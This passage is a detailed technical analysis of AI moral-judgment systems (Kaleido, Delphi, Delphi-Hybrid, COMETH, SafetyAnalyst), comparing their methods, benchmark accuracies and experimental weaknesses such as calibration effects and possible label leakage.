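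To build the list for a new act, Kaleido sorts its 100 candidates by relevance and works down from the top. It drops a candidate if its relevance is below a cutoff, or if its wording or meaning is too close to that of an item already on the list. Values, rights and duties each have their own cutoffs. Sorensen and colleagues chose these settings to make the lists resemble GPT-4's, so human verdicts did not influence this step either. Crowdworkers preferred these lists to those from a version that wrote the whole list in one pass.

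The published code includes this output for "biking to work instead of driving".

| Consideration | Relevance | Supports | Opposes | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duty to be environmentally responsible | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Right to choose one's mode of transportation | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.00 | 0.74 |
| Environmental sustainability | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Health and fitness | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
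| Right to a clean environment | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Duty to obey traffic laws | 0.99 | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.86 |
| Convenience | 0.98 | 0.03 | 0.75 | 0.22 |
| Duty to promote health | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The weighted sum multiplies each row's three valence probabilities by its relevance and adds up the columns. The totals are 5.37 for "supports", 0.74 for "opposes" and 1.81 for "either". Dividing each total by their sum, the simplest way to turn them into probabilities, gives 68%, 9% and 23%, so the verdict is that biking to work is good.

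When a dataset has a neutral label, a high "either" total can produce a neutral verdict. ETHICS and Moral Stories have no such label, so Sorensen and colleagues set the "either" valence to zero and compared only "supports" and "opposes". In the biking example, this gives 88% for "supports" and 12% for "opposes".

The relevance scores hardly affect this result, because they only range from 0.98 to 1.00. The filter has already removed the candidates with low scores, so the calculation is close to an equal-weight sum of the kind Dawes tested. If other lists look like this one, Kaleido's verdict depends mostly on which considerations are on the list and whether each one supports or opposes the action.

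The list also repeats ideas, with three entries about the environment and two about health. Kaleido removes near-duplicates only within each type, so a value, a right and a duty that express the same idea can all stay on the list. Keeping one entry for each idea would reduce "supports" from 68% to 49% and raise "opposes" from 9% to 15%. That wouldn't change the verdict here, but it might in a closer case.

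Repetition does more harm when the model misinterprets the act. In one of Sorensen and colleagues' sample outputs, for "driving at the maximum speed of the road", Kaleido labels rule-following, law-abiding behavior and the duty to follow traffic laws as opposing the act. If the phrase means driving at the speed limit, all three labels are wrong for the same reason. Safety, the right to safety, and the right to life and physical integrity also count against the act. Only efficiency supports it, so summing the scores would count a legal way to drive as wrong. This is a small example of correlated errors, which adding more scores can't cancel.

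### The comparison on four datasets

Sorensen and colleagues ran the weighted sum on the four parts of the Norm Bank without training on its labels. They then used logistic regression, a simple statistical model, to calibrate the outputs to each dataset's labels. The figures are the percentage of cases in which the verdict matched the human label.

| | Social Bias Frames | ETHICS | Moral Stories | Social Chemistry |
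|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaleido | 64.4 | 77.9 | 75.4 | 48.2 |
| Kaleido with label calibration | 69.3 | 78.0 | 76.2 | 63.0 |
| Delphi | 82.9 | 86.2 | 86.5 | 78.0 |
| Majority class | 63.1 | 51.6 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
| Random guessing | 33.3 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 33.3 |

Without calibration, Kaleido beats the majority-class baseline by more than 25 points on ETHICS and Moral Stories, but by less than two points on Social Bias Frames and Social Chemistry.

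Calibration adds 14.8 points on Social Chemistry, which removes about half of Kaleido's original 29.8-point deficit against Delphi. The regression used for calibration did not use the description of the act, so the information behind this gain was already in Kaleido's scores, but the original rule for turning scores into labels did not suit the dataset. Calibration adds 4.9 points on Social Bias Frames, 0.8 on Moral Stories and 0.1 on ETHICS.

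The difference probably comes from the neutral label. ETHICS and Moral Stories have two labels that are about equally common, so the natural rule is to pick whichever of "supports" and "opposes" has the larger total, and a regression can hardly improve on it. A third label requires thresholds, and there is no obvious place to set them. Kaleido's "either" (the consideration could count for or against the act) also differs from the annotators' "discretionary" (the act is up to the individual). For example, eating an apple is good for one's health and nothing counts against it, so adding up Kaleido's scores would give "good", while annotators may well choose "discretionary". A regression can learn that mild, unopposed support usually means "discretionary" in this dataset.

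The labels in Social Bias Frames may also not match the options Kaleido was given. Jiang and colleagues describe the labels as binary, since a post either has offensive or lewd implications or doesn't. But random guessing scores 33.3%, which implies that Kaleido chose among three options. If annotators' labels never or rarely used one of the three, Kaleido would be wrong nearly every time it picked that option, and a regression would quickly learn to avoid it.

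After calibration, Kaleido closes 76% of the gap between the majority-class baseline and Delphi on ETHICS, 72% on Moral Stories, 52% on Social Chemistry and 31% on Social Bias Frames. A pipeline that has never trained on a human verdict therefore recovers most of Delphi's advantage over the baseline on clear-cut cases. It does much worse on online posts, where the right label depends on what the annotators counted as offensive.

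### What the remaining gap could be made of

After calibration, Delphi still leads Kaleido by 13.6 points on Social Bias Frames, 8.2 on ETHICS, 10.3 on Moral Stories and 15.0 on Social Chemistry. The two systems differ in design, training labels and size, and each could contribute to the lead.

Model size probably explains only a small part of the gap, since Delphi lost less than two points of accuracy when Jiang and colleagues trained it from the smaller T5-large. But that test compared two supervised direct predictors, and size could matter more for a pipeline that has to generate its own considerations.

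Training on the labels is a much likelier explanation for Delphi's lead. Delphi learned from the annotators' habits in all four datasets, such as where they draw the line between "good" and "discretionary" and which jokes they count as offensive. Calibration gives Kaleido only a small part of this knowledge. In the pilot, newer models averaged 78.5% on ETHICS questions, almost identical to Kaleido's 78.0% and well below Delphi's 86.2%, even though some of them are far more capable than Delphi. The two studies may have used different questions, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that Delphi's lead on ETHICS reflects familiarity with the dataset more than better moral judgment.

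Delphi's lead doesn't consistently grow with the amount of training data from each source. The lead is largest on Social Chemistry, which supplies nearly nine-tenths of the Norm Bank, and smallest on ETHICS, which supplies the least. But it is larger on Social Bias Frames than on Moral Stories, which has five times as many examples. There are only four datasets, and they also differ in subject and number of labels, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of training data.

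Extra computation can't explain Delphi's lead, because Kaleido uses far more of it per case.

The remaining factor is decomposition itself, which could lower Kaleido's accuracy, raise it or have no effect. If training on the labels adds 15 points on Moral Stories, Kaleido's deficit of 10.3 would mean that decomposition raised its accuracy by almost five points. If training adds only five, decomposition or something else must have lowered Kaleido's accuracy by about another five. The table is consistent with both possibilities.

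The missing control is one base model trained on the same labels both ways. A researcher could train copies of the 3-billion-parameter Flan-T5 on the Norm Bank's training examples and test them on the same unseen cases. One copy would predict the label directly from the description. A second would list and score considerations, and the same labels would train every learned part of its pipeline, including its valences, weights and cutoffs. The second copy would also need ValuePrism to learn what considerations look like, so a third should train on ValuePrism as a side task but predict the label directly, like the network without a bottleneck that Koh and colleagues trained on x-rays.

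An easier test would not train any system on the labels. GPT-4 would be the most informative direct predictor, because Kaleido's valences imitate GPT-4's. If GPT-4's direct verdicts on these four datasets were better than Kaleido's, the loss would have occurred either when the smaller network learned from GPT-4 or when its scores were added up. GPT-4's 79.5% on the Norm Bank can't be compared directly with Kaleido's figures, because it covers the whole bank, including the statements to agree or disagree with, while Kaleido's figures are for the four moral-acceptability datasets separately.

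### Transfer to the ETHICS benchmark

The Norm Bank uses only part of the ETHICS benchmark. The full benchmark has five subsets, each based on a different way of thinking about morality, and each subset has a normal test set and a harder one. Sorensen and colleagues compared Kaleido with ChatGPT on all five. Kaleido again had no training on the task, while ChatGPT's prompt included a few examples.

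| Subset | Kaleido (normal / hard) | ChatGPT (normal / hard) | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice | 17.5 / 13.3 | 17.6 / 13.4 | 6.3 |
| Deontology | 19.8 / 15.1 | 20.6 / 13.8 | 6.3 |
| Virtue ethics | 33.1 / 22.2 | 24.9 / 22.0 | 8.2 |
| Utilitarianism | 76.5 / 66.6 | 59.4 / 55.1 | 50.0 |
| Commonsense morality | 71.5 / 64.7 | 80.3 / 68.8 | 50.0 |
| Average | 43.7 / 36.4 | 40.6 / 34.6 | 24.2 |

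The scores on justice and deontology are low partly because ETHICS groups related questions and gives credit only if a system gets the whole group right. Random guessing would get four yes-or-no questions all right 6.3% of the time. If errors were independent, Kaleido's 17.5% on justice would correspond to about 65% accuracy on individual questions.

Kaleido averages 3.1 points higher than ChatGPT, but the difference varies widely by category. Kaleido scores 17.1 points higher on utilitarianism and 8.2 higher on virtue ethics, but 8.8 lower on commonsense morality. The two models are within a point of each other on the other two categories. On the hard sets, Kaleido's lead on virtue ethics shrinks to 0.2 points.

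For this benchmark, Sorensen and colleagues wrote templates that turn each task into questions about a consideration chosen in advance. For justice, Kaleido scores the valence of fairness, meaning whether it supports or opposes the scenario, and this determines the verdict. For virtue ethics, it scores the relevance of a character trait. Kaleido doesn't generate a list of considerations here, so the results show how well its individual scores carry over to new tasks but don't test the weighted sum.

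The template for utilitarianism helps explain Kaleido's large win there. The task is to say which of two scenarios is more pleasant. Kaleido scores the value of pleasure for four statements: the first scenario is more pleasurable than the second, the second is less pleasurable than the first, and the same two with the scenarios swapped. It then adds up the answers, so a bias toward whichever scenario comes first, or toward the word "more", tends to cancel out. The task also involves a single consideration, which suits Kaleido because it learned to score one consideration at a time. It is unclear how much of the 17 points comes from the scores and how much from asking four times, because ChatGPT's result doesn't include a comparable set of reworded questions.

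Commonsense morality, where Kaleido loses, requires an overall verdict on an act, so the template has to compress considerations that may conflict into one answer. Kaleido's own results allow a rough comparison of the template with the weighted sum. The template gets 71.5% on the benchmark's commonsense subset, and the weighted sum gets 77.9% on the Norm Bank's ETHICS cases, which come from the same subset. The same network produced both scores, but the 6.4-point difference may not come from listing considerations, because the Norm Bank uses only the subset's short scenarios, which may be easier. Running both methods on the short scenarios would take little work and would hold the network and its training fixed.

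Kaleido's results also depended partly on labels. Sorensen and colleagues tried up to ten templates per task and kept the one that did best on the first 1,000 training examples. Choosing a template this way relies on labels much less than training does, but it's comparable to the few examples that ChatGPT saw.

Jiang and colleagues also ran a version of this test on Delphi, after training it further on 100 examples from each subset. It outscored Unicorn and plain T5-11B, trained on the same examples, by 2.5% to 100.9% in relative terms. Training on everyday verdicts therefore also transfers to other moral frameworks. But Delphi had additional training and Kaleido did not, so these results can't show which kind of knowledge transfers better.

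### What the scores offer besides a verdict

Sorensen and colleagues suggest two other uses for Kaleido's scores. One is to identify acts that people disagree about. If some considerations strongly support an act and others strongly oppose it, the verdict depends on which of them a person puts first. They measure this with entropy, which is low when one outcome has nearly all the probability and high when the probability is spread out:

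H = −Σ p log p

The sum is over the possible verdicts, and p is the probability of each verdict according to Kaleido's totals. With natural logarithms and two verdicts, H is 0 when one verdict is certain and 0.69 when both are equally likely. With three verdicts, the maximum is 1.10.

Sorensen and colleagues found that high entropy was associated with ambiguity and controversy in two datasets. MoralChoice has 687 scenarios with low ambiguity and 680 with high ambiguity. For Social Chemistry, crowdworkers had estimated what share of people would agree with a judgment, so the researchers compared judgments with estimates of at least 99% to those with estimates below 50%. Sorensen (2025) reports in *Steps Towards the Pluralistic Alignment of Language Models* that an entropy cutoff of 0.42 correctly sorted 81% of the MoralChoice scenarios, and a cutoff of 0.74 correctly sorted 70% of the Social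 Chemistry judgments.

This is a real signal from a system that was never trained on disagreement. The accuracies are somewhat inflated, though, because the researchers chose each cutoff for its performance on the same data. The Social Chemistry figures also depend on crowdworkers' guesses about how many people would agree, which may be wrong.

High entropy doesn't always mean conflict, either. In the biking example, the probabilities of 68%, 9% and 23% give an entropy of 0.82. That is above the Social Chemistry cutoff, so biking to work would count as controversial if Sorensen and colleagues turned totals into probabilities in the same way. Most of the uncertainty comes from traffic laws and the right to choose one's transport, which Kaleido marks as "either". Whether these count for or against biking depends on the details, but few people would argue over them.

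To test Kaleido on extreme cases, Sorensen and colleagues wrote descriptions of ten plainly bad acts, such as genocide and lying to someone just to hurt them, and ten plainly good ones. Kaleido generated no considerations supporting the bad acts and none opposing the good ones.

Delphi, a direct predictor, also assigns a probability to each label, so anyone with access to the model could measure its uncertainty by computing the entropy of those probabilities. It is an open question whether Delphi's entropy would identify disputed cases better or worse than Kaleido's, and a fair test would run both models on MoralChoice. Unlike Delphi, Kaleido can also show the reason for the uncertainty, for example, that honesty opposes a lie while a friend's well-being supports it.

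The other use is steering, in which a user sets the weight of an unwanted consideration to zero. The repeated entries make this harder, because someone who wants to leave the environment out of the decision about biking has to find and remove three rows. Removing only "environmental sustainability" lowers "supports" from 68% to 63%, while removing all three lowers it to 48%.

Steering would be more valuable if the adjusted verdicts matched the judgments of people who hold the corresponding values. Testing that requires labels linked to individual annotators, but the four-dataset comparison uses majority labels. Sorensen also notes that ValuePrism describes values in only a few words and that many of its situations are moral dilemmas, which limits how closely the scores can represent a particular person. The same dissertation therefore tries having one language model write a longer description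 of a person's values from their past ratings, which a second model uses to predict new ratings. The descriptions kept more than 70% of the predictive information in the ratings. A person can read and edit such a description, much as they could edit Kaleido's weights, but the second model predicts directly from the description without summing weighted scores.

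## Delphi-Hybrid, a trained predictor with rules and partial judgments added

Comparing Delphi-Hybrid with Delphi avoids the main weakness of the comparison between Kaleido and Delphi, because both systems use the same trained predictor. Jiang and colleagues left Delphi unchanged and added a second stage that collects partial judgments about an act, some from Delphi and some from hand-written rules, and derives the verdict from them. The hybrid was 3.7% more accurate than plain Delphi on difficult queries from the public demo and 2.0% less accurate on a sample of the Norm Bank.

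Delphi-Hybrid was built because Delphi sometimes makes mistakes that people rarely make, especially on odd queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkir also found some inconsistencies when they gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires in *Does Moral Code have a Moral Code?*. Delphi-Hybrid follows Rawls, who amended his 1951 proposal twenty years later so that general principles could correct the patterns in people's judgments. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues still listed the fuller use of such principles as an open research question.

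### Gathering partial judgments

The system starts from a short description, such as "shooting a bear to save your child". GPT-3 writes paraphrases, for example "defending your child by shooting a bear". A filter keeps a paraphrase only if it matches the original in length and semantic roles (who does what to whom) and the two imply each other.

A parser also splits the description into parts at words such as "because", "if", "by" and "for". The main event contains the leading verb, here "shooting a bear", and the secondary event is the rest, "save your child". Delphi then labels the original, the paraphrases and the parts as positive, neutral or negative.

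Applying the rules requires information about what an act is likely to involve, which the description often leaves out. COMET, a language model trained on 1.33 million pieces of commonsense knowledge, supplies this information. In one illustration, COMET infers from "kills a bear" that the person wanted to protect themselves, needed a gun beforehand and seems brave. It produces five guesses for each of 11 kinds of relation, or 55 per event.

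The system counts the morally significant terms in these guesses and applies rules to the counts. The rules draw on the philosopher Bernard Gert, who tried to set out the moral system that thoughtful people use without stating it. His ten principles include rules against killing, causing pain, disabling and deceiving. One rule in the system weighs considerations in a limited way, by comparing keyword counts. It returns "neutral" if the guesses point to "protect consciousness" more strongly than to "do not kill", on the grounds that saving lives may justify killing.

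Jiang and colleagues implemented each principle in several ways, for example once for the whole event and once for its parts, so one principle can contribute several judgments. They chose Gert's list to show that the method works and don't endorse it over other moral theories.

### Choosing which judgments to keep

The judgments form a graph in which each judgment is a node and an edge connects two nodes that violate a logical constraint. There are three kinds of constraint: identity (two nodes express the same moral concept, so they should agree), entailment (one node implies another) and contradiction (two nodes conflict). For example, if Delphi calls an act neutral but calls a paraphrase of it negative, an edge connects the two judgments.

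The system then chooses which nodes to keep by solving

maximize Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the system keeps node i and 0 if it discards it, and wᵢ is the node's weight. The second sum covers the edges, and xᵢⱼ is 1 unless the system keeps both nodes on the edge. Delphi's judgments of the original event and its paraphrases have a weight of 3, while its judgments of the parts and the rules' judgments have a weight of 1. Jiang and colleagues chose these weights by testing them on development data, which is set aside for tuning. This is a maximum satisfiability (MAX-SAT) problem, where the goal is to find the solution that meets the most conditions when none meets them all. The verdict is the majority vote of the remaining nodes.

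Under this rule, discarding a judgment lowers the score by that judgment's weight and raises it by one point for each retained judgment it clashes with. Removing a judgment with a weight of 3 therefore raises the score only if it clashes with at least four retained judgments, while a judgment with a weight of 1 needs at least two clashes. The retained judgments can still contradict each other. If the only clash is between Delphi's verdicts on the event and on one paraphrase, keeping both scores 6 and discarding either scores 4, so both stay.

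The weights also matter less than they appear to. They affect which judgments are kept, but according to the published description, the final vote counts each remaining judgment once. Delphi's verdict on the full event is hard to remove, but it counts no more in the vote than a single keyword rule. A principle with two implementations gets two votes, the same problem as Kaleido's repeated entries about the environment.

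Without edges between judgments, a MAX-SAT solver only counts weighted votes. *Are You the A-hole?* (Munir, Rodoshi and colleagues, 2026) applies one to comments from a Reddit forum where users judge each other's conduct. GPT-5.1 read each comment for four claims, namely whether the poster did harm, meant to, showed empathy and apologized. It also rated the quality of the comment's reasoning, which set the comment's weight. Nothing links the four claims, so the solver picks the side with more total weight on each one, and a decision tree turns the four results into a verdict. On 600 controversial posts, this verdict differed from the label on the top-scoring comment 62% of the time, and Munir and colleagues report 86% agreement with independent human evaluators. Delphi-Hybrid's edges connect different judgments, so its solver can do more than count votes, though counting would give the same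 results in the published examples.

### Two worked examples

Jiang and colleagues illustrate the graph with the query "mass genocide for greater good", which plain Delphi labels neutral.

| Judgment | Source | Weight | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass genocide for greater good | Delphi, original event | 3 | Neutral |
| Mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good | Delphi, paraphrase | 3 | Negative |
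| Mass genocide in the name of the greater good | Delphi, paraphrase | 3 | Negative |
| Mass genocide | Delphi, part | 1 | Negative |
| Achieve a greater good | Delphi, part | 1 | Positive |
| Do not kill (two versions) | Rules | 1 each | Negative |
| Moral impartiality (two versions) | Rules | 1 each | Negative |
| Moral valency (two versions) | Rules | 1 each | Negative |

Delphi's neutral verdict on the original phrase is the judgment most likely to be removed. It clashes with both paraphrases, but two clashes are too few to remove a node with a weight of 3. It is removed if it also clashes with at least two of the other seven negative judgments, which come from "mass genocide" and the six rules. The positive verdict on "achieve a greater good" needs only two clashes to be removed.

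The final verdict would be negative even if the optimization discarded nothing, because nine of the 11 judgments are negative and would win the vote. The three full-length phrasings would be enough on their own, since Delphi calls two of them negative and one neutral. Asking Delphi the same question in three wordings would therefore have corrected this mistake without splitting the event into parts or applying any moral rules.

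The rules matter more in the bear example, where they change the outcome. Delphi labels "shooting a bear to save your child" negative, the paraphrase neutral, "shooting a bear" negative and "save your child" positive. Negative is therefore the most common of its four judgments. Of the five rule judgments, one is negative, from a rule about killing, and four are neutral. Across all nine, neutral leads with five votes to three negative and one positive, and the hybrid's verdict is neutral, again without any need to discard a node.

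### Unusual cases against ordinary ones

To test the hybrid, Jiang and colleagues collected queries from the public demo about morally charged topics that are difficult for Delphi. They labeled each query by the majority vote of five annotators and measured two-class accuracy separately for unanimous and ambiguous queries. A gain on the unanimous queries would be more convincing than one on the ambiguous queries, because their labels don't depend on a close vote.

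The hybrid gained 3.7% on these adversarial queries and lost 2.0% on the Norm Bank sample, probably measured in percentage points. With two classes, every verdict the second stage changes either corrects an error or creates one. If it changed 10 verdicts in every 100, a gain of 3.7 would mean about seven corrections and three new errors, and a loss of 2.0 would mean four corrections and six new errors. Distinguishing the gain from chance at the usual 95% level would then take about 280 queries, and distinguishing the loss would take about 960.

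Theory predicts this pattern. On the Norm Bank, where Delphi had many training labels, the added judgments have few errors to correct and can override a good answer. Splitting an act into parts can also remove what makes it wrong. For example, mowing the lawn at night is rude, but neither mowing the lawn nor nighttime is rude by itself. On unusual queries, Delphi's verdict on the full phrase is less reliable, and simpler parts such as "mass genocide" may be easier to judge.

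But part of the gain may come from how the researchers chose the test queries. A set of queries chosen because they are hard for Delphi will contain more of Delphi's mistakes than a random set would. Another system with the same overall accuracy but different mistakes would tend to beat Delphi on that set. New queries on the same topics, selected without looking at Delphi's answers, would remove this advantage.

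If we take both figures at face value, whether the trade is worthwhile depends on what people ask. If every error counts equally, the hybrid is more accurate overall only if more than about 35% of queries are adversarial (2.0 / 5.7). Few applications would see that many. But some errors are more serious than others, as approving of genocide is worse than misjudging a question about lawn care. If an error on an adversarial query counts ten times as much, the break-even share falls to about 5%.

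Jiang and colleagues call the loss minimal and the gain notable, because systems that people can inspect often sacrifice accuracy. The graph lets a user trace a verdict to particular judgments and correct a rule that gives the wrong result. Jiang's later research statement, *Humanistic, Pluralistic, and Coevolutionary AI Safety and Alignment*, cites the 3.7% gain but not the 2.0% loss, which makes the hybrid look like an improvement with no downside.

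The notes to the public code for *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*, by Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, describe the rule-based mechanism as optional. A system might keep most of the gain and avoid most of the loss by answering ordinary queries with plain Delphi and building the graph only for strange or grave ones. It would need a reliable way to tell them apart, and each misrouted query would reduce the benefit.

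### What the comparison isolates

Delphi supplies judgments to both systems, so differences in Norm Bank training or predictor size can't explain the gap. But the hybrid differs from plain Delphi in several ways at once.

Delphi-Hybrid uses more computation than plain Delphi, since the genocide query requires five judgments from Delphi instead of one, plus calls to GPT-3 and COMET. The natural control would be a vote over repeated answers from plain Delphi. The hybrid also uses more knowledge. GPT-3 can supply other ways to phrase an act, COMET was trained on its own collection of everyday causes and effects, and the rules contain moral principles that the researchers selected. An improvement from any of these would be real, but it wouldn't show that dividing a judgment into considerations helps.

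Jiang and colleagues also tuned Delphi-Hybrid on development data, setting the weights according to results and choosing the morally significant terms by looking at development events. They did not comparably adjust plain Delphi for the test. If the development data included adversarial queries from the demo, some of the 3.7% could reflect a better fit to that kind of query, much as label calibration raised Kaleido's scores without changing its judgments.

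An ablation, which removes one component at a time and measures the effect, could separate these explanations. The article reports no ablations of the hybrid, such as versions with only paraphrases, only parts or only rules, or one that replaces the optimization with a simple vote. The two worked examples suggest that the results would vary by case, since paraphrases alone are enough for the genocide query and the rules are decisive for the bear query. These tests would take little compute because, once the judgments for each query are stored, each ablation only requires a new count over the same nodes, with no further model calls.

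The most informative comparison may be with a direct predictor that has better training. Jiang and colleagues also built Delphi+, which they trained on the Norm Bank and 78,131 queries from the demo. At least three annotators judged each query and corrected Delphi's answer if it was wrong. The additional data covered social justice and trade-offs between costs and benefits. The researchers give "mass genocide for greater good" as an example of a trade-off missing from the Norm Bank. In a test of whether the model affirms human rights for 213 social groups, Delphi+ had an error rate of 0.7%, compared with 1.3% for Delphi.

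Delphi+ and Delphi-Hybrid both address the same kind of mistake, Delphi+ with more labels and Delphi-Hybrid with more structure. The published comparison tests the hybrid only against plain Delphi, so it leaves open whether the structure does anything that more labels would not. Anyone repeating the experiment should also check whether Delphi+ supplied the hybrid's judgments, because the public code stores the component that reasons over the graph in the Delphi+ folder. If it did, the hybrid benefited from labels that plain Delphi was not trained on, and those labels could account for some of the gain.

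## COMETH and SafetyAnalyst, pipelines with weights fitted to labels

COMETH and SafetyAnalyst learn from labeled examples how much each consideration should count, whereas Kaleido adds up its scores without fitted weights and Delphi-Hybrid uses weights set by hand after tests on development data. COMETH predicts whether people blame or support an act, and SafetyAnalyst predicts whether a request to an AI system is unsafe to answer. Both papers report clear wins over direct prediction, but the direct predictors compared with COMETH had no access to the labels it learned from, and SafetyAnalyst's lead over the best specialized classifier depends on how results are averaged across test sets.

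### How COMETH reaches a verdict

Morlat, Chartouny and colleagues (2025), in *Morality Is Contextual*, built COMETH to predict how the circumstances of an act change people's judgment of it. They started from the ambiguous half of MoralChoice and wrote 300 short scenarios, partly with GPT-4. There are 50 scenarios for each of six actions that break one of Gert's rules: euthanasia, killing to protect, lying to support someone, lying out of self-interest, stealing and joining an illegal protest. Each of the 101 participants, most of them Spanish or French, answered "blame", "neutral" or "support" for 50 scenarios, so about 17 people judged each scenario.

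COMETH uses a language model to reduce each scenario to its core action, so a father stealing food to feed his starving children becomes "stealing" and is grouped with the other thefts. This step was unnecessary for these scenarios, because a standard clustering method recovered the six actions almost perfectly from the original wording (0.98, where 1 is a perfect match), while the model's summaries gave 0.90 at best. Morlat and colleagues caution that their scenarios have unusually uniform wording.

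COMETH then sorts the thefts into clusters by how people judged them, ignoring what happens in them. It compares the shares of blame, neutral and support for a scenario with those for each existing cluster, using the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p log(p/q)

Here p is the share of each answer for the scenario and q is its share in the cluster. Suppose 60% of people support a theft, 30% are neutral and 10% blame the thief. The scenario's divergence from a cluster with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% is 0.04, below the cutoff of 0.12, so it can join that cluster. Its divergence from a cluster with shares of 30%, 30% and 40% is 0.28, which is too high. If no cluster is close enough, the scenario starts a new one, and COMETH merges clusters that become too similar. The father ends up in the same cluster as a soldier who takes rations from enemy camps to feed his platoon.

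Morlat and colleagues tuned the cutoff on artificial samples of 1,000 judgments each, but a real scenario has about 17. With so few, a scenario's divergence from its own true cluster would exceed 0.12 by chance about one time in eight, so some of the clusters may reflect sampling noise.

Next, a language model reads the scenarios in each cluster and names five features they share, avoiding moral terms. It then marks every feature as present or absent in every scenario. For the father, it marks 8 of 25 features as present. "Food for family" and "urgent need" clearly fit. The other six are "during disaster", "from neighbors", "from warehouses", "fruit from stall", "snacks from cafeteria" and "winter essentials", none of which follows from the scenario as printed in the paper. The marks therefore look noisy, although Morlat and colleagues present this example as evidence that the model marks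 features as a person would.

Finally, COMETH learns a weight for each feature, choosing the weights that make scenarios' actual clusters most probable given their features. To judge a scenario, it finds the most probable cluster and returns that cluster's most common answer. In a euthanasia scenario, for example, the feature "explicit consent only" raises the probability of a cluster that people mostly support. The verdict is bound because the marks and weights determine it.

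### Reconciling 30% with 45%

Morlat and colleagues report that COMETH matches the majority judgment about 60% of the time, compared with about 30% when they ask the same three language models (Mistral 7B, Llama 8B and Qwen 80B) for a verdict directly. But in their detailed results, Qwen's direct answers average 44% to 46%, depending on the wording of the prompt, and Llama's average up to 64%.

The discrepancy seems to come from unusable answers, meaning those that were not one of the three labels. With one prompt, Llama gave no usable answer to any euthanasia scenario, yet its listed agreement with people on those scenarios is 100%, so the listed figures must count unusable answers as matches. Subtracting the unusable answers gives an average of 30%, the same as the headline figure.

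| Model | Direct, as listed | Unusable answers | Direct, corrected | COMETH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 8% | 28% | 60% |
| Llama 8B | 51% | 35% | 16% | 57% |
| Qwen 80B | 45% | 0% | 45% | 59% |
| Average | 44% | 14% | 30% | 59% |

The headline comparison is therefore accurate as an average, but results differ widely between models. Llama's 16% is partly due to its failure to follow instructions, especially with the two prompts that also asked for a confidence score. Qwen always answered in the right format, and its gain is about 15 points, far less than a doubling.

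The gain also varies by action. These figures average over the prompts that Morlat and colleagues tried.

| Action | COMETH with Llama | COMETH with Mistral | COMETH with Qwen | Qwen directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Killing to protect | 85% | 93% | 91% | 54% |
| Stealing | 85% | 85% | 79% | 34% |
| Euthanasia | 73% | 67% | 67% | 15% |
| Illegal protest | 41% | 47% | 54% | 62% |
| Lying to support | 31% | 35% | 35% | 59% |
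| Lying out of self-interest | 29% | 33% | 31% | 44% |

Qwen's direct answers beat COMETH on protest and on both kinds of lying, whichever model COMETH uses. On lies, COMETH does about as well as picking one of the three labels at random.

More than half of Qwen's average gain comes from euthanasia. Qwen's score of 15% is well below random guessing, which suggests that it consistently gave one answer where most participants gave another. Label calibration, which also helped Kaleido on Social Chemistry, could correct that using a few of the participants' judgments.

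### What COMETH knew that the direct prompts did not

COMETH learned from the participants' judgments, while the directly prompted models received none. A fitted pipeline should beat an unfitted prompt even if splitting the judgment into parts doesn't help, because its weights reflect how this group of people tends to answer. The comparison between Kaleido and Delphi had the opposite imbalance, since there the direct predictor was the one trained on labels.

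The simplest way to use the labels would be to always give the most common answer for each action. Morlat and colleagues don't report how accurate this would be, but it could work very well for some actions. In a separate test with handwritten features, COMETH apparently put only 38% of thefts in the right cluster but gave 74% the right label. Several clusters must therefore share a most common answer, so choosing between them doesn't affect the score. COMETH's score of 79% to 85% on theft may therefore depend little on its features.

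Information about the test labels may also have leaked into the predictions. Morlat and colleagues used cross-validation, repeatedly fitting the weights on 48 of an action's 50 scenarios and predicting the other two. But as they describe the method, they derived the clusters and features from all 50 scenarios before cross-validation began. Because the clusters depend on human judgments, they can carry information about a test scenario's label into its prediction.

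Suppose a thief takes firewood from a neighbor, and people's judgments put this scenario in the third cluster. The language model reads that cluster and lists "firewood from neighbor" as one of its features. COMETH's actual list for theft includes this item, along with "toys from peers" and "smartphone after hours", and these items appear to describe single scenarios. COMETH summarizes each cluster by how often its features occur. If that summary still includes the firewood scenario when the scenario is tested, the feature points to the cluster that the scenario's own human label put it in.

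On a separate set of 50 thefts, COMETH's weighting method identified the right cluster 82% of the time, compared with 46% for logistic regression. The size of this gap is surprising because logistic regression is also a simple weighted model. Leakage could help explain it if the summaries included the test scenarios. But leakage can't fully explain COMETH's performance, because the summaries alone were not enough to produce good predictions. Without learned weights, COMETH's agreement with the majority fell to between 17% and 40%, depending on the model and prompt, and averaged 27%.

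COMETH was also tested with hand-written features, which describe the circumstances that the researchers deliberately varied when they wrote the scenarios. It averages 59% with these, the same as with the features the language models named. But it scores 94% on protests, about twice its score with the models' features, and only 44% on killing to protect, about half its score with them. Leakage could explain why the models' features do so much better on killing to protect, although the hand-written ones may have missed what mattered to people.

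Repeating the clustering and feature naming within each round of cross-validation, without the two test scenarios, would settle the matter. The direct models should also get the same 48 labeled scenarios, either in the prompt or through fine-tuning (further training on those examples). If COMETH still did better with these controls, that would be evidence for the intermediate features. So far, COMETH mainly shows that having some information about how these participants answer improves predictions of their answers.

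### SafetyAnalyst's tree of harms and benefits

*SafetyAnalyst*, which judges whether a request to an AI system would be unsafe to answer, separates fitting from testing more cleanly. Li, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) fitted its weights to one set of labels, froze them and then tested the system on other benchmarks.

SafetyAnalyst takes a request, assumes that an AI has answered it helpfully, and lists the people and groups this could affect. For each person or group, it lists actions that could follow and the harmful or beneficial effects of each action. It rates each effect's likelihood and extent (from minor to major) and labels whether the effect is immediate. Li and colleagues call the result a harm-benefit tree. Their categories of harmful effects draw partly on Gert and Rawls, as Delphi-Hybrid does.

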